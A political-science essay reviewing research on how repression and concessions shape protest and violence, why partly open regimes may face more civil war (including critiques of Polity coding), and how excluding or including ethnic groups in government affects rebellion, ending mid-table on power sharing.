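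The monthly data make it easier to see whether attacks came before talks, but they do not establish why. Groups that can carry out many attacks may also be stronger in other ways, and governments have more reason to negotiate with strong groups whatever their methods. Rebels might also attack more when they expect talks, to improve their bargaining position.

Even if terrorism wins concessions, other groups won't necessarily copy it, though Thomas gives one example of how they might. In 2012, Israel negotiated a ceasefire with Hamas after a series of attacks, while Fatah, Hamas's Palestinian rival, had made no progress by nonviolent means. Members of Fatah said that this might force them to reconsider. The contrast between Israel's responses to the two groups troubled them, and Israel could have reduced it either by refusing to talk to Hamas or by offering Fatah something first.

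## Mixing concessions with repression, and how dissidents change tactics

When a government makes one form of dissent harder, others become relatively more attractive. A movement that can no longer march may turn to violence, a shift called tactical substitution. Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, used this idea to explain why studies disagreed about whether repression raises or lowers dissent. He modeled an opposition group that chooses its tactics rationally, and concluded that repressing nonviolent activity reduces it but increases violence, and that the effect on total dissent depends on how the government accommodates the group. He also concluded that consistent policies of repression and accommodation reduce dissent, while inconsistent ones increase it.

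### When violence becomes the cheaper method

Suppose a group needs 100 units of pressure to win a concession that it values at 350. Each protest adds 5 units, and the group loses 10 in time, injuries and arrests. Each attack adds 20 units, and the group loses 60. The group therefore loses 2 per unit of pressure through protest and 3 through violence, so it holds 20 protests. If the government doubles the losses from protesting, the group loses 4 per unit through protest, and five attacks would achieve the same result with smaller losses. The table adds two other policies.

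| Government policy | Cost of a protest | Cost of an attack | Cheapest way to win | Total cost | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 60 | 20 protests | 200 | Protests |
| Represses protest | 20 | 60 | 5 attacks | 300 | Attacks |
| Represses both | 20 | 120 | 20 protests | 400 | Gives up |
| Represses protest but concedes to it more readily | 20 | 60 | 10 protests | 200 | Protests |

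In the last row, each protest adds 10 units of pressure because the government is more willing to respond to it. The group stays peaceful even though protesting is as dangerous as in the second row. This is one way accommodation can change the effect of repression.

If the group valued the concession at only 250, it would give up as soon as the government doubled the cost of protesting. The same crackdown could therefore end one movement and turn a more motivated one violent.

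The example also suggests why inconsistency might increase dissent. If the government steadily represses both methods, the group gives up. If the government is mild every other month, the group can wait for a mild month and win at a cost of 200.

Substitution could explain some of the conflicting findings about repression. When the government in the example represses protest, a researcher who counts protests would accurately report a fall from 20 to none, and one who counts attacks would accurately report a rise from none to five.

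Real movements rarely switch so completely. Fighting requires weapons and skills that many protesters lack, and some movements have stayed nonviolent under severe repression. Dissidents may also turn to something other than protest or violence, such as appeals for foreign help. MERIP's *Rethinking Political Change in Iran from Protest to War* (2026) describes a letter that Iranian opposition figures, including the Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi, sent to President Trump on 10 January. They wrote that every way of curbing the repression had reached a dead end, and asked for international assistance.

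Pierskalla's *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* (2009) criticises Lichbach for modelling only the dissidents' choice and not the government's. A government that expects repression to turn protesters violent may leave them alone. If so, most of the crackdowns researchers observe will be ones where the government thought violence unlikely, and the data will understate how much repression could shift dissidents from protest to violence.

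### The test in Peru and Sri Lanka

In *Repression and Dissent* (1998), Moore used data from Peru and Sri Lanka to test Lichbach's theory against two rivals. Dipak Gupta had argued that the response to repression depends mainly on the type of regime. Karen Rasler had argued that repression reduces dissent at first but increases it later. Most earlier studies added up events by month or year, which can hide who acted first. Moore instead arranged events in sequence to see what dissidents did after the state responded to them.

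The data supported Lichbach. Dissidents who met repression tended to replace nonviolence with violence, or violence with nonviolence. Neither rival theory found support.

This is good evidence that substitution happens, but weaker evidence against the other theories. Two countries are very few for ruling out an effect of regime type. A sequence shows the order of events but not the time between them, so it may not be the best way to look for a delayed reaction. Evidence that dissidents switch methods also does not establish Lichbach's separate claim that inconsistent policies increase dissent.

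In a wider review of research on violent extremist groups, START (2012), an American consortium that studies terrorism, also found that state coercion mostly increases violence or makes groups change tactics. It suggested that perhaps only autocracies can achieve complete quiet through harsh deterrence, which roughly fits Zhukov's claim that only extreme violence suppresses rebels.

### Concessions and repression in Iran

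Rasler studied the Iranian revolution in the year before the Shah left the country in January 1979, using counts of protests and strikes, their spread to new places, and the government's concessions and repression. Repression reduced protest in the short run but increased it later, because it helped protest spread across the country. She inferred that repression frightened people at first, while the protests that continued showed others that many Iranians were willing to oppose the government. Concessions also increased protest.

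In Iran in 1978, a ruler who watched only the first few days after a crackdown would have thought it was working. Any concessions he then made would have come at about the same time as the delayed reaction, and people could have read them as a sign of weakness. But Iran is a single case, and it interests researchers because the government fell.

Inclán's *Repressive Threats, Procedural Concessions, and the Zapatista Cycle of Protests* finds that repressive threats in Mexico again reduced protest at first and increased it later, which supports Rasler on the point that Moore rejected. However, combining threats with procedural concessions had no statistically significant effect, either immediately or later. Rasler's finding about repression's delayed effect therefore has more support than her finding about mixed policies.

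Unlike the Shah, Iran's government responded to the 2026 uprising with repression rather than reform, according to Takeyh in *Iran’s Uprising Is Similar to 1979—But It’s Not a Revolution Yet*.

### Israeli policy and Palestinian attacks

Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, compared the effects of conciliation and repression on terrorism. They argued that governments usually try to deter terrorism through punishment and neglect how much people gain by abstaining from it. Threatening punishment does not improve the conditions that may lead people to support violence.

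They used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli actions and corrected the results by hand because about 30% contained errors. This gave them 6,070 actions between June 1987 and December 2004. They compared the number of actions towards Palestinians each month with the number of Palestinian attacks the following month, controlling for attacks in the previous four months. The data include 1,208 attacks but none from 1993, the year of the first Oslo agreement, because the boxes holding that year's records were lost.

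During the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, each additional conciliatory act was followed by about 5% fewer attacks the next month (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 9%). Each additional repressive act was followed by about 2% more (0.5% to 4%). At these rates, ten more conciliatory acts in a month would be followed by about 42% fewer attacks, and ten more repressive acts by about 23% more. Repression did not significantly reduce attacks in any period.

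In the earlier periods, a few conciliatory acts were associated with more attacks, and attacks fell only once Israel had made many such gestures. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that people may have doubted Israel's sincerity when it made only a few. The last two columns below follow from their estimates.

| Period | Average attacks a month | Average conciliatory acts a month | Attacks peak after | Attacks are fewer than after no conciliatory acts at |
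|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Intifada, 1987–1993 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7 acts | 15 acts or more |
| Oslo period, 1993–2000 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 12 acts | 25 acts or more |
| Second Intifada, 2000–2004 | 7.8 | 8.1 | No peak | Any number |

Dugan and Chenoweth report that, for all periods together, attacks dropped when Israel made more than eight conciliatory acts in a month. Their curve peaks at eight acts, and each further act goes with fewer attacks. But estimated attacks stay higher than after a month with no conciliation until about 16 acts, and even 15 in a month would have been very unusual in the First Intifada. The earlier periods therefore give only weak support for the idea that enough conciliation reduces attacks. The comparison with no conciliation is also uncertain, especially for the Oslo period, when only about two of the 76 months had no conciliatory acts.

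The categories are also broad. Conciliatory actions include praising Palestinians as well as withdrawing troops, and repressive actions include pessimistic comments as well as missile strikes. Israel may have been more conciliatory when it expected calm, and past attacks are only a partial measure of what it expected. The case may also be unusual, since Schrodt and Yilmaz studied several Middle Eastern conflicts and found clear evidence of protest following repression only for Palestinian Islamist groups.

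Every month in the data included at least one repressive act, so the study can't show what conciliation would do without repression. Dugan and Chenoweth also estimated a separate effect for each policy and didn't test whether it changed when Israel used more of the other.

### Three kinds of mixed policy

A government can mix concessions and repression by alternating between them, by treating moderates and extremists differently, or by letting its agencies follow different policies. Evidence against one of these approaches may not apply to another, although people often discuss them as if they were the same.

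The evidence is most unfavourable to alternation, in which a government makes a group an offer, cracks down on it, and then makes another offer. Lichbach's theory predicts that this will increase dissent, and Iran fits the prediction. But persistent dissent may also cause alternation. In later work on Peru and Sri Lanka, which deMeritt describes, Moore found that governments tended to switch between repression and accommodation whenever dissent followed the policy they were using. A government has no reason to switch if dissent stops, so alternation would be associated with more dissent even if it did no harm. Alternation still seems a bad policy, since each crackdown makes the next promise less credible, but the data probably exaggerate the damage.

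A government that concedes to moderates and uses force against extremists can still treat each group consistently. In De Vogel and Sun's model, a concession can end a protest by separating moderates from extremists. The Second Intifada offers some evidence on a similar policy towards armed groups. Israeli conciliatory acts that benefited the general Palestinian population were associated with fewer attacks, and repression that affected that population was associated with more. Acts aimed at suspected militants, whether conciliatory or repressive, had no statistically significant effect.

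During the Oslo period, three repressive acts against suspected militants in a month, about the average, were associated with roughly 2.4 times as many attacks the next month as when there were no such acts. Israel may have arrested people because it expected attacks, so this doesn't show that the arrests caused them. Dugan and Chenoweth also cite research by Benmelech and colleagues, which found that during the Second Intifada, demolishing the homes of suicide attackers' families reduced later suicide attacks, while preventive demolitions sharply increased them.

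A policy of concessions to the population and force against militants may still work, but the evidence suggests that it fails if the force also hits the people the concessions are meant to win over. Militants may try to provoke such force, because a harsh response to an attack can destroy the trust that would otherwise draw support away from them. The government would then have to maintain its concessions and limit its force to militants just after an attack, when voters are probably most eager for retaliation.

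A government may also end up with a mixed policy without choosing one, as when police beat the people its ministers are negotiating with. As deMeritt notes, soldiers and police have some discretion and can commit abuses that nobody ordered. Protesters can't easily tell whether the government is lying to them or has lost control of its police, and in either case they have less reason to trust its promises. The remedies differ, though, because a more generous offer won't help if the government can't make its own officers respect it.

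There is little evidence on how much harm such divisions do. Dugan and Chenoweth recorded whether each Israeli act came from politicians, the military, the courts or the police, but their models don't separate the acts by source. Their data could show whether attacks rise when soldiers and politicians take opposing approaches.

### How governments choose

DeMeritt argues that repression is often easier for a government than accommodation, because the state already has soldiers and police and doesn't have to give anything up. A government can also try what political scientists call diversion, provoking a dispute with another country in the hope that its own public will forget its complaints and rally behind its leaders.

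Davies (2016), in *Policy Selection in the Face of Political Instability*, studied repression, concessions and diversion abroad using monthly data from 1990 to 2004. In his model, unrest, repression, concessions and behaviour towards other countries could each affect the others in the following month. He found little evidence of diversion under any type of regime.

Autocracies used repression in 35% of incidents of unrest and democracies in 17%. Among states with a foreign rival, the figures were 41% and 28%. Autocracies with rivals tended to answer unrest with both repression and concessions. They were more likely to repress after conceding and less likely to concede after repressing. This looks like the alternation Lichbach warned about. Davies thinks these rulers repressed to correct an impression of weakness.

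In states with a foreign rival, Davies found that concessions increased unrest under every type of regime. Across all states, concessions reduced unrest in democracies and autocracies but increased it in partly open regimes. Partly open regimes nevertheless tended to respond to unrest with concessions rather than more repression. Davies concludes that opponents are more likely to exploit a concession when the government faces a threat abroad. That is plausible, but states with rivals may differ in other ways, such as having larger armies or more divided populations.

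Monthly data may also miss much of the exchange between governments and dissidents. *The Dynamic Relationship between Protest and Repression* (Carey 2006) used daily data from nine Latin American and African countries and found that each side reacted most strongly to the other's hostile acts within one to four days. Each side also tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, though this link was weaker.

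Davies's measure of unrest has a more serious limitation, because it adds together demonstrations, threats, seizures and the use of force. In the invented example, repression replaced 20 protests with five attacks. By this measure, unrest would have fallen by 75%.

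## Civil-war risk in partly open regimes

Many political scientists think that partly open regimes, where Davies found that concessions increased unrest, are also more likely to have a civil war than either harsh autocracies or full democracies. Researchers call this pattern the inverted U because of the shape it makes when risk is plotted against level of democracy.

The usual explanation is that people in a harsh autocracy can hardly organise, while people in a full democracy can vote the government out, so they have less reason to fight it. A partly open regime lets people organise but gives them little chance of winning office. It may also arrest and beat enough people to anger the rest, yet be too weak to stop them. In the terms of Wucherpfennig's game, openness raises the challengers' chance of winning (p), while weak institutions keep the government's promises from being credible (a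 low Ω).

Communist Bulgaria shows how even a little openness can help an opposition. In the 1980s an environmental movement asked the government to deal with pollution. Slantchev and Matush (2019) write in *The Authoritarian Wager* that the government knew some members were using the movement to express opposition they could not voice elsewhere. It could not easily tell them from members who cared only about pollution. But communist rule ended without a civil war, so the example supports only the part of the explanation about organising.

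### The original finding

*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2001) found that between 1816 and 1992, democracies and harsh autocracies had few civil wars, and the regimes between them had the most. Brookings (2017) calls it the first major test of this inverted-U pattern. Like most later studies, the study relied on the Polity dataset, which scores each country's regime every year from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic).

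Many intermediate regimes have changed recently, which might explain their higher risk of civil war. Hegre and colleagues found evidence that recent change and intermediate status are separate risks. Violence was more common after political change, whether towards democracy or autocracy, but intermediate regimes were still the most prone to civil war after accounting for how long each regime had lasted.

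In an influential 2003 article on insurgency, Fearon and Laitin instead saw partly open regimes as weak states whose rulers lack the means to be successful autocrats. According to Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), they stressed whether a state can pay for an army and whether rebels have advantages such as rough terrain. If Fearon and Laitin are right, the inverted U is real but openness doesn't cause it, so a strong state could open up safely and a weak one would still be in danger if it closed down again.

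Some evidence fits this reading. Researchers have measured political weakness by how often leaders gain or lose office irregularly, for example through a coup. When they hold this measure constant, more democratic countries have a lower risk of civil conflict.

### How a civil war can produce a middling score

A country's Polity score is the sum of five components. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, point out that the two components about political participation also record political violence, including civil war. This problem comes mainly from a code for "factional" politics. Vreeland (2008), in *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, quotes the coding rules, which describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" and mention civil war as a possible sign of extreme factionalism.

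The table scores an invented one-party state and an invented democracy, each before and after its politics turns violently factional.

| Component | Range | One-party state, calm | One-party state, factional | Democracy, calm | Democracy, factional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of participation | −2 to +3 | −2 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Regulation of participation | −2 to 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
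| Competition for the top office | −2 to +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| Openness of the top office | −1 to +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Constraints on the executive | −3 to +4 | −1 | −1 | +4 | +4 |
| **Polity score** | **−10 to +10** | **−7** | **−3** | **+10** | **+7** |

Researchers usually count scores from −5 to +5 as partly open. The one-party state therefore now counts as partly open, although it chooses its leader as before and nobody has gained any rights. The democracy also moves towards the middle but stays in the democratic range. When a state's central authority collapses, Polity gives it a special code instead of a score, and a version of the data that many researchers use converts that code to 0, the midpoint of the scale.

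Using the previous year's score doesn't solve the problem, because violence often builds up before it is deadly enough to count as a war. For example, a coder could have recorded factional politics during the three years before the fighting in Eritrea counted as a conflict. A researcher would then have found a partly open regime just before the war began.

Vreeland removed the two participation components, leaving a scale from −6 to +7 based on how chief executives take office and what limits their power. On this scale, the inverted U disappeared. He concluded that the original finding reflected a link between political violence and civil war rather than one between institutions and civil war.

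This is a serious problem for the original evidence, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. The theory depends on whether people can organise, and Vreeland removed the components that measure this, however badly. A scale based only on the executive can't distinguish a ruler who tolerates opposition parties from an equally powerful ruler who bans them.

The middle of the scale is also hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to violence. Two countries with a score of 0 may have little in common, because different combinations of component scores can produce the same total. Cheibub and colleagues count 1,512 possible combinations, though few occur. About 71% of cases score −7 or lower or +7 or higher. Polity agrees closely with Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties across all cases (a correlation of 0.90, ignoring the sign), but less closely when the extreme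 cases are left out (0.67). The two measures therefore disagree most about regimes in the middle, which are central to the inverted U.

### Replies and later tests

Goldstone and colleagues answered Vreeland by dropping the total score and sorting regimes into five types, based on how the chief executive takes office and how competitive political participation is. They then compared 65 civil-war onsets between 1955 and 2003 with 195 cases of stability from the same regions and years. They recorded each country's regime two years before the war and controlled for infant mortality, wars in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. The last column converts their odds ratios into yearly risks, using an invented risk of 0.5% for full autocracies.

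| Regime type | Odds ratio for civil war | 95% confidence interval | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 1 | Reference group | 0.5% |
| Partial autocracy | 7.0 | 2.1 to 23.8 | 3.4% |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 2.7 | 0.6 to 12.4 | 1.3% |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 28.5 | 6.9 to 118 | 12.5% |
| Full democracy | 1.7 | 0.3 to 10.4 | 0.9% |

Partial autocracies include Jordan, which allowed a good deal of participation but did not let voters choose who ruled. Their higher risk supports the inverted U. However, Goldstone and colleagues separated factional from non-factional regimes only among partial democracies, so some partial autocracies may also have had factional politics. Partial democracies without factionalism were not detectably at higher risk than full autocracies, so the peak of the curve consists of factional democracies, the category with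 the coding problem.

Goldstone and colleagues tested whether factionalism was merely a proxy for violence by adding measures of protest and political violence from another dataset. The results for regime type did not change significantly. They concluded that the danger comes from polarised elites who treat politics as winner-take-all in a country with incomplete democratic institutions. Venezuela in the early 2000s is one of their examples.

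This reply is fairly convincing against the idea that the factional code only counts riots, but weaker against the possibility that later events influenced the coders. For historical cases, Polity's coders generally gave a regime the same codes for as long as it lasted and ignored small yearly changes. If a regime ended in civil war, the violence of its last years could have shaped the code for earlier ones, and using the code from two years before the war would not remove the problem.

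Vreeland's objection matters less for forecasting than for policy. The model correctly classified 80% of the civil-war onsets and 81% of the stable cases, and an early-warning system can use a symptom as a predictor. But a government deciding whether to allow opposition parties needs to know about causes. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces Polity, has since defined factionalism to include periods when central authority has collapsed. That may help with forecasting, but it strengthens Vreeland's objection, because civil war can cause such a collapse.

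Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, counted over 100 studies of whether violence is more common in intermediate regimes and found the results inconclusive. Most of these studies had assumed the shape of the relationship in advance and chosen an arbitrary definition of the middle. Jones and Lupu instead used many decision trees, which repeatedly split the data wherever doing so improves prediction, so the relationship can take any shape. They found the most consistent support for an inverted U, with violence peaking in the middle, in minor civil conflicts, and no support for it in repression. Partly open regimes could still repress less effectively than autocracies, as the usual explanation requires, but they don't seem to repress more.

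*Electoral democracy and civil war* (2016) used an index that ties each level of democracy to specific electoral institutions. In its worldwide analysis, hybrid regimes did not have the highest risk of civil conflict. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War*, which used V-Dem's more detailed data, noted that scholars had challenged most earlier findings about the level of democracy and changes in it.

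The democratic end of the curve is uncertain too. In Goldstone and colleagues' data, the odds of civil war in full democracies could have been anywhere from less than a third to ten times those in full autocracies. Ruggeri and colleagues (2025), in *Political violence in democracies*, argue that democracy was never as peaceful as it seemed. Some kinds of partly open regime probably have more small armed conflicts, but the evidence that risk generally peaks halfway between autocracy and democracy is weak.

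### Applying the claim to the United States

The Center for Systemic Peace has applied this research to the United States. In 2016 it recoded American political competition as factional, which lowered the country's score from +10 to +8. It warned that the model of Goldstone and colleagues now put the United States at high risk of instability. The score fell to +5 at the end of 2020, just below the threshold for democracy, and returned to +8 in 2021. The Center scored the country at 0 from 20 January 2025, called the change a "presidential coup", and no longer considered the United States a democracy.

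The score of 0 consists of +3 for competitive elections, −3 for unlimited executive authority and 0 for the two participation components together. Seven of the eight points lost in the latest fall seem to come from the judgement that nothing limits the president, so factionalism explains little of the fall. A coder who thought the president still faced substantial limits would give +2 for that component, for a total of +5. The Center's public dataset stops at 2018, after which the Center lost its government funding, so outsiders can't check whether it would judge other countries by the same standard.

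Even if the score is right, it is weak evidence that civil war is likely. In the model, moving from full democracy to factional partial democracy multiplies the odds of civil war by about 16, which would raise a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600. Goldstone and colleagues also classed all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as full democracies, so they had little or no evidence about rich factional democracies.

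The model's estimate is more alarming for "adverse regime change", which is mostly a large shift from democracy towards autocracy. The same move multiplies the odds of such a change by about 45. The Center says one has now happened, but it both issued the warning and coded the outcome, so this is not an independent test of the model.

### What a liberalising government should expect

When an autocracy begins to liberalise, it becomes partly open and goes through a regime change at the same time. It matters whether the danger comes from being partly open or from the change itself. The invented figures below show the chance of at least one civil war in 20 years under each explanation. In the first column, the yearly risk is 1% in an autocracy, 2% in a partly open regime and 0.5% in a democracy. In the second, it is 1% in every regime, except in the five years after any change, when it is 3%.

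| Government's path | Only the level matters | Only recent change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stays closed | 18% | 18% |
| Opens halfway and stops | 33% | 26% |
| Opens halfway, closes again after five years | 22% | 33% |
| Opens halfway, becomes a democracy after five years | 16% | 33% |
| Becomes a democracy at once | 10% | 26% |

If the risk of civil war depends on the level of openness, a government should not stop halfway. If it comes from change, every step carries its own risk, including a step back, and the risk fades if the government leaves the new system alone. Reforming in stages may feel cautious, but it is then worse than a single reform. If partly open regimes are at risk only because they are weak states, the path of reform makes no difference, and the government would do better to pay its soldiers and officials.

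Hegre and colleagues' results suggest that the risk of civil war depends on both how open a regime is and whether its openness has changed. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* also finds that partly open regimes are most likely to have a civil war in their early years. But neither study shows what would happen to a government that opened up by choice, because governments often open up when they are already in trouble.

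Slantchev and Matush offer an explanation based on a model in which a ruler can use bans, surveillance and arrests to make all political action riskier. This also discourages his supporters, who already have what they want and see little need to take risks for him. A ruler strong enough to deter all but the most extreme opponents keeps repressing. A somewhat weaker one may do better to stop preventive repression altogether, because his supporters will then see that they could lose and may come out to defend him.

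Opening up is a gamble for a ruler. If his opponents don't care enough to act, he stays in power, and if he has overestimated his support, he falls peacefully. If both sides have enough committed people, a destructive conflict follows. Slantchev and Matush think this helps explain why the Arab Spring led to a shaky democracy in Tunisia, a military coup in Egypt and a civil war in Syria. Because even a modest loss of coercive power can lead a ruler to open up, weakness could cause both the opening and the war. A study that compared countries that opened up with countries that stayed closed would then exaggerate the danger of opening.

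The order of reforms may matter as much as their speed. In Besley and Persson's model, the more the institutions force whoever wins power to share public money with the losers, the more money must be at stake before either side arms. Even partial limits on the winner therefore help, and regimes in the middle are not the most dangerous. That fits the finding that partial democracies are most dangerous when politics is winner-take-all, and it suggests limiting what the winner can take before holding an election that one side expects to lose. But the model takes these limits as given, while a government that has just begun to reform has to persuade its opponents that the limits will hold.

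## Including ethnic groups in government before a war

A regime's place between autocracy and democracy doesn't show which ethnic groups hold office. A country with competitive elections can still keep an ethnic group out of every cabinet, and an autocrat can give ministries to all the large groups. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) examined both regime type and exclusion from government. Partly open regimes had significantly more ethnic conflict under standard Polity scores, but not under Vreeland's corrected version. Exclusion predicted conflict even after controlling for regime type.

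### What counts as inclusion

In the Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) data, a group is included in government if its representatives have real influence over executive decisions. Coders look at the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and army, and give most weight to whatever matters most in that country, such as the army in a military dictatorship. Seats in parliament don't count. The data cover a group if at least one organisation claims to represent it in national politics, or if the state discriminates against it politically.

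The table shows how often conflict began in each category between 1946 and 2005. The data cover 155 countries, and each conflict caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

| Status | Meaning | Group-years | Conflict onsets | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Holds all executive power | 1,672 | None, by definition | – |
| Dominance | Rules with token members of other groups | 1,709 | None, by definition | – |
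| Senior partner | Has the larger part in a shared government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner | Has a smaller part | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy | Has influence in a region but not at the centre | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| Powerless | Has no influence at either level | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discrimination | The state deliberately keeps it out of both | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Separatist autonomy | Controls territory it has declared independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

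The Sara of Chad moved through several of these positions. They dominated the state from independence in 1960 until 1978. By 1991 they were a junior partner in a coalition led by a smaller group, and a rebellion began in their name that year. EPR therefore records this as a rebellion by an included group, although Cederman and colleagues think the Sara's frustration over losing their earlier dominance explains it better than their inclusion does.

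### Exclusion and recent loss of power

Cederman and colleagues report that conflict began in 0.66% of group-years for excluded groups and 0.23% for included ones. But the figure for included groups counts those that ruled alone, which had no reason to rebel against a government they controlled. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33%, half the rate for excluded groups. Groups with regional autonomy, which EPR counts as excluded, had the lowest rate of all. Autonomy may prevent rebellion about as well as a share of the cabinet does, or governments may grant it mainly to groups that pose little threat.

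The contrast is stronger after controlling for group size, past conflict, national income and population. Exclusion then multiplies the odds of conflict by about 3.4 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 5.7), and a loss of power in the previous two years ("downgrading") multiplies them by about 5.2 (2.4 to 11.2). Downgrading appears to have the larger effect, but this is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Both results held in comparisons of groups within the same country, and when only wars with at least 1,000 deaths in a year were counted. Larger excluded groups were more likely to rebel, but size made no detectable difference among groups in government.

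A group that has just lost its place in government is both excluded and downgraded, which multiplies its odds of conflict by about 17. If its risk in government was 0.3% a year, the risk rises to about 5% a year for two years and then falls to about 1%. Because exclusion can last a long time, the lower risk still adds up to about 17% over the next eighteen years, compared with roughly 10% over the first two.

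Cederman and colleagues attribute the effect of downgrading to anger. People who lose status and blame others for it become angry, and their leaders can use that anger to recruit fighters. But a group shut out for generations may be just as angry. It usually lacks the officers, money and contacts that a newly expelled group still has. In terms of Wucherpfennig's game, the expelled group's chance of winning (p) will probably fall as the ruler replaces the group's officers, so it has a reason to fight soon. Rulers can also exclude weak groups for decades without provoking a war, which makes long exclusion look safer than it would be for a strong group.

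Some of the effect may run in the opposite direction, because a ruler who learns that a minister is plotting will try to dismiss him. The evidence on groups that lost power but stayed in government also rests on only two conflicts. One was in Togo, where President Eyadéma had long favoured his own Kabré group. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991, but he and his army allies launched a coup later that year. The other was a 1984 coup attempt in Cameroon, after power had passed from a Fulani-dominated government to one led by a Beti president.

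Bringing new groups into government takes power away from the people who already have it, so any policy of inclusion can downgrade one group while it accommodates another, as the case of Togo suggests.

Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug developed the argument about exclusion in a 2013 book. *Power-sharing*, by Bormann, Cederman and colleagues, draws on the book for examples of conflicts that exclusion triggered, such as those in apartheid South Africa, Guatemala, and Ethiopia before 1991. Wucherpfennig says the book stresses that including a group reduces its grievances.

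### Whether inclusion explains the decline in ethnic war

If exclusion leads to war, ethnic wars should become rarer as governments accommodate more groups. Cederman, Gleditsch and Wucherpfennig argued in 2017 that growing accommodation helps explain why ethnic civil war declined after the mid-1990s. Their paper revisited a prediction the political scientist Ted Gurr made in 2000.

The rates in the table give a rough idea of how much of a decline in onsets accommodation could explain. If governments moved one in ten of all groups from exclusion into shared government, and each moved group took on the average rate for its new status, the worldwide rate of onset would fall by about 7%. If they instead moved one in ten from discrimination to regional autonomy, it would fall by about 14%. Including groups in government therefore probably could not explain a large decline by itself. Ending discrimination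 and granting autonomy could explain more, provided that the differences between the categories are causal.

Conflict has since risen again, and UCDP's total for 2025 was a record. Accommodation therefore didn't lead to a lasting decline in conflict. But the rise doesn't show that inclusion stopped working, because the total mixes ethnic rebellions with other conflicts and doesn't separate groups in government from groups outside it. The rise would count against the theory if included groups now rebelled about as often as excluded ones.

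Wucherpfennig's data run to 2017 and so include part of the rise. Inclusion still reduced conflict after he corrected for reverse causation. But an average over seven decades could hide a weaker effect in recent years. Two of the worst recent wars fit the theory well. The war in Syria began under a government that gave the Sunni majority little power, in a region where exclusion had hardly declined. The war in South Sudan began in 2013, after the president had removed his most powerful rival from office.

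### Why rulers exclude groups that could rebel

Roessler (2011) argues in *The Enemy Within* that rulers expel powerful ethnic rivals from government to reduce the risk of a coup, even though doing so raises the risk of a civil war.

A 1979 agreement in Chad divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among the three main warring parties. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) recounts that the defence minister, Hissène Habré, used his troops to attack the government and had won by 1982. Habré then ruled the country, and in 1989 he faced a civil war against an insurgency led by his former chief of staff, Idriss Déby.

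Roessler combined EPR with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions in sub-Saharan Africa. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than to exclude other groups in government. In the first three years after a purge, those allies and their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. At that ratio, a yearly risk of 0.5% would become about 8%. The figure is close to the 17 implied by the worldwide estimates, but both results use the same data on groups' status, so they aren't independent evidence.

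Former allies are dangerous partly because they know how to seize power and have already done it. Purging them also deprives the ruler of information. In *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa* (2016), Roessler describes how Sudan's government had relied on local intermediaries to contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir and his allies then began to fear that the network of the Islamist leader Hassan al-Turabi would take over the state. The regime split along ethnic and regional lines and lost many of those intermediaries, so it was less able to prevent the next rebellion there.

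In South Sudan, President Salva Kiir, a Dinka, dismissed his whole cabinet and his vice president, Riek Machar, a Nuer. In December 2013 fighting broke out within the presidential guard. Machar escaped the capital and began to raise a rebellion among the Nuer. That month, Roessler described how each side's precautions had frightened the other. A ruler who fears a coup fills the army with loyalists, his partners take this as a sign that he means to get rid of them, and they prepare to strike first.

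Other research supports both halves of the trade-off. Jonathan Powell's *Trading Coups for Civil War* (2014) found that efforts to prevent coups generally raise the risk of civil war. According to Paine, members of African ethnic groups that hold posts in central government attempt coups more often, and succeed more often, than members of groups that don't. Bormann and colleagues found that more inclusive governments faced fewer rebellions by excluded groups but more fighting among their own members. Wimmer, Cederman and Min's *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (2009) also found that governments with many power-sharing elites were especially prone to conflict.

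The EPR figures understate this risk of inclusion because they count a coup only if it causes at least 25 deaths. But for most citizens, a coup that kills few people is much less harmful than a civil war. Inclusion may therefore be better for the country even when exclusion is safer for the ruler, who makes the decision and could lose his office or his life in a coup. Coups can also start wars. When Machar failed to overthrow an earlier leader of the southern rebels in 1991, the movement split and fought along ethnic lines. One massacre that November killed an estimated 2,000 or more people.

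### When both sides can threaten the capital

Power sharing nevertheless survives in some weak states. Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that it can do so without strong institutions or outside mediators if each side could credibly threaten to retake the state after being shut out. The ruler then shares power because the rival is too strong to exclude safely, and the rival is discouraged from using its share to seize full control because the ruling group could fight its way back.

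In this invented example, group A holds the presidency and group B is its rival. If they share power, each gets half the value of the state, or 0.50. Either group can instead seize everything by surprise, but the other will then fight to return, and each side loses 0.15 in the war. If the ousted group has a 45% chance of retaking the capital, seizing power is worth 1 − 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.40, less than the 0.50 from sharing.

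| Pair of groups | A's chance of retaking the capital | B's chance of retaking it | Value to A of seizing power | Value to B of seizing power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
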